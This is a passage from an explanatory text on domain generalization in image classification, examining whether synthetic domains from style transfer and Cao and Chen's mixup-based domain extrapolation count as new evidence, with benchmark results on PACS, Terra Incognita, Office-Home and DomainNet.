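| Originals and two IPMix sets | 63.4 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus the three imitated styles | 69.9 | 64.9 | 55.4 | 31.1 |

Adding the imitated styles to IPMix raised accuracy by 6.5 points on PACS and lowered it by 5.5 points on the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita. Enomoto warns that testing on PACS alone could lead researchers to develop techniques that work only for changes of style. To keep the test fair, he left out the matching transformation for each target, so training included no edge images when sketches were the target. But choosing the other transformations relied on knowing that the benchmark's domains differ in artistic style.

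Enomoto also compared synthetic domains with real ones, keeping the total number of training images equal. One network was trained on a single domain and two IPMix sets, and the other on equal shares of three real domains. Accuracy with real domains rose steadily with the number of images. Accuracy with synthetic domains depended heavily on the source domain, and for some sources it was higher than with real domains. A good transformation can therefore raise accuracy more than two extra real domains, but identifying the good sources required labelled target data.

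Cao and Chen (2024), in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, let the sources themselves determine the new domains. Ordinary mixing produces domains between the sources, so they run the calculation in reverse to get domains outside them. They describe each source by the mean and variance of its images in each colour channel. For three sources with means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃, and positive weights that sum to 1, the mean of the domain beyond source 3 is

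(μ₃ − λ₁μ₁ − λ₂μ₂) / λ₃.

With means of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, this gives 4.5, outside the original range. The method then mixes these outer domains and rescales the training images to match the resulting means and variances.

However, if all three sources have a mean of 2, the formula gives 2 for any choice of weights. Extrapolation therefore cannot change an average that the sources share, although the target may have a different one. A separate formula enlarges the variances, but the designers chose it without evidence from a new domain. Rescaling colour channels also leaves every outline and patch of shading in place, so it cannot turn a photograph into a line drawing.

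Cao and Chen report that, with a ResNet-18, the method still raised ERM's accuracy on sketches from 76.9 to 81.2 per cent, and on PACS as a whole from 82.8 to 84.8. Mixing between the sources alone gave 84.5, so going outside them added about 0.4 points. The average gain was smaller on Office-Home (1.0 points) and DomainNet (0.2). As with style transfer, the gain on sketches probably comes from the model relying less on colour and contrast.

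Cao and Chen motivate the method with an error bound that improves as the number of domains N grows. When the distance between the source and target populations is zero, one of its terms is

√(ln(N/δ) / (2(N − 1))).

For N = 3 and δ = 0.05, this term equals 1.01, so the bound gives no guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1. With 100 domains, the term would fall to 0.20. But the bound assumes that domains are independent draws from a meta-distribution. If 97 of the 100 were computed from the other three, they would not be independent, and counting them would improve the guarantee even though no new domain had been observed.

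Synthetic domains therefore count as new evidence only where outside data went into making them. CartoonGAN learned its style from real cartoons, so its output carries some information about cartoons that a set of photographs lacks. The rest of the information comes from the designer, who decides what to vary and asserts that the label stays the same. In effect, the designer specifies a family of shifts by example. This can be valuable when the designer knows the application. For example, an engineer might darken daytime photographs because the cameras will also run at night. On PACS, the designer can justify imitating drawings only by already knowing something about the target.
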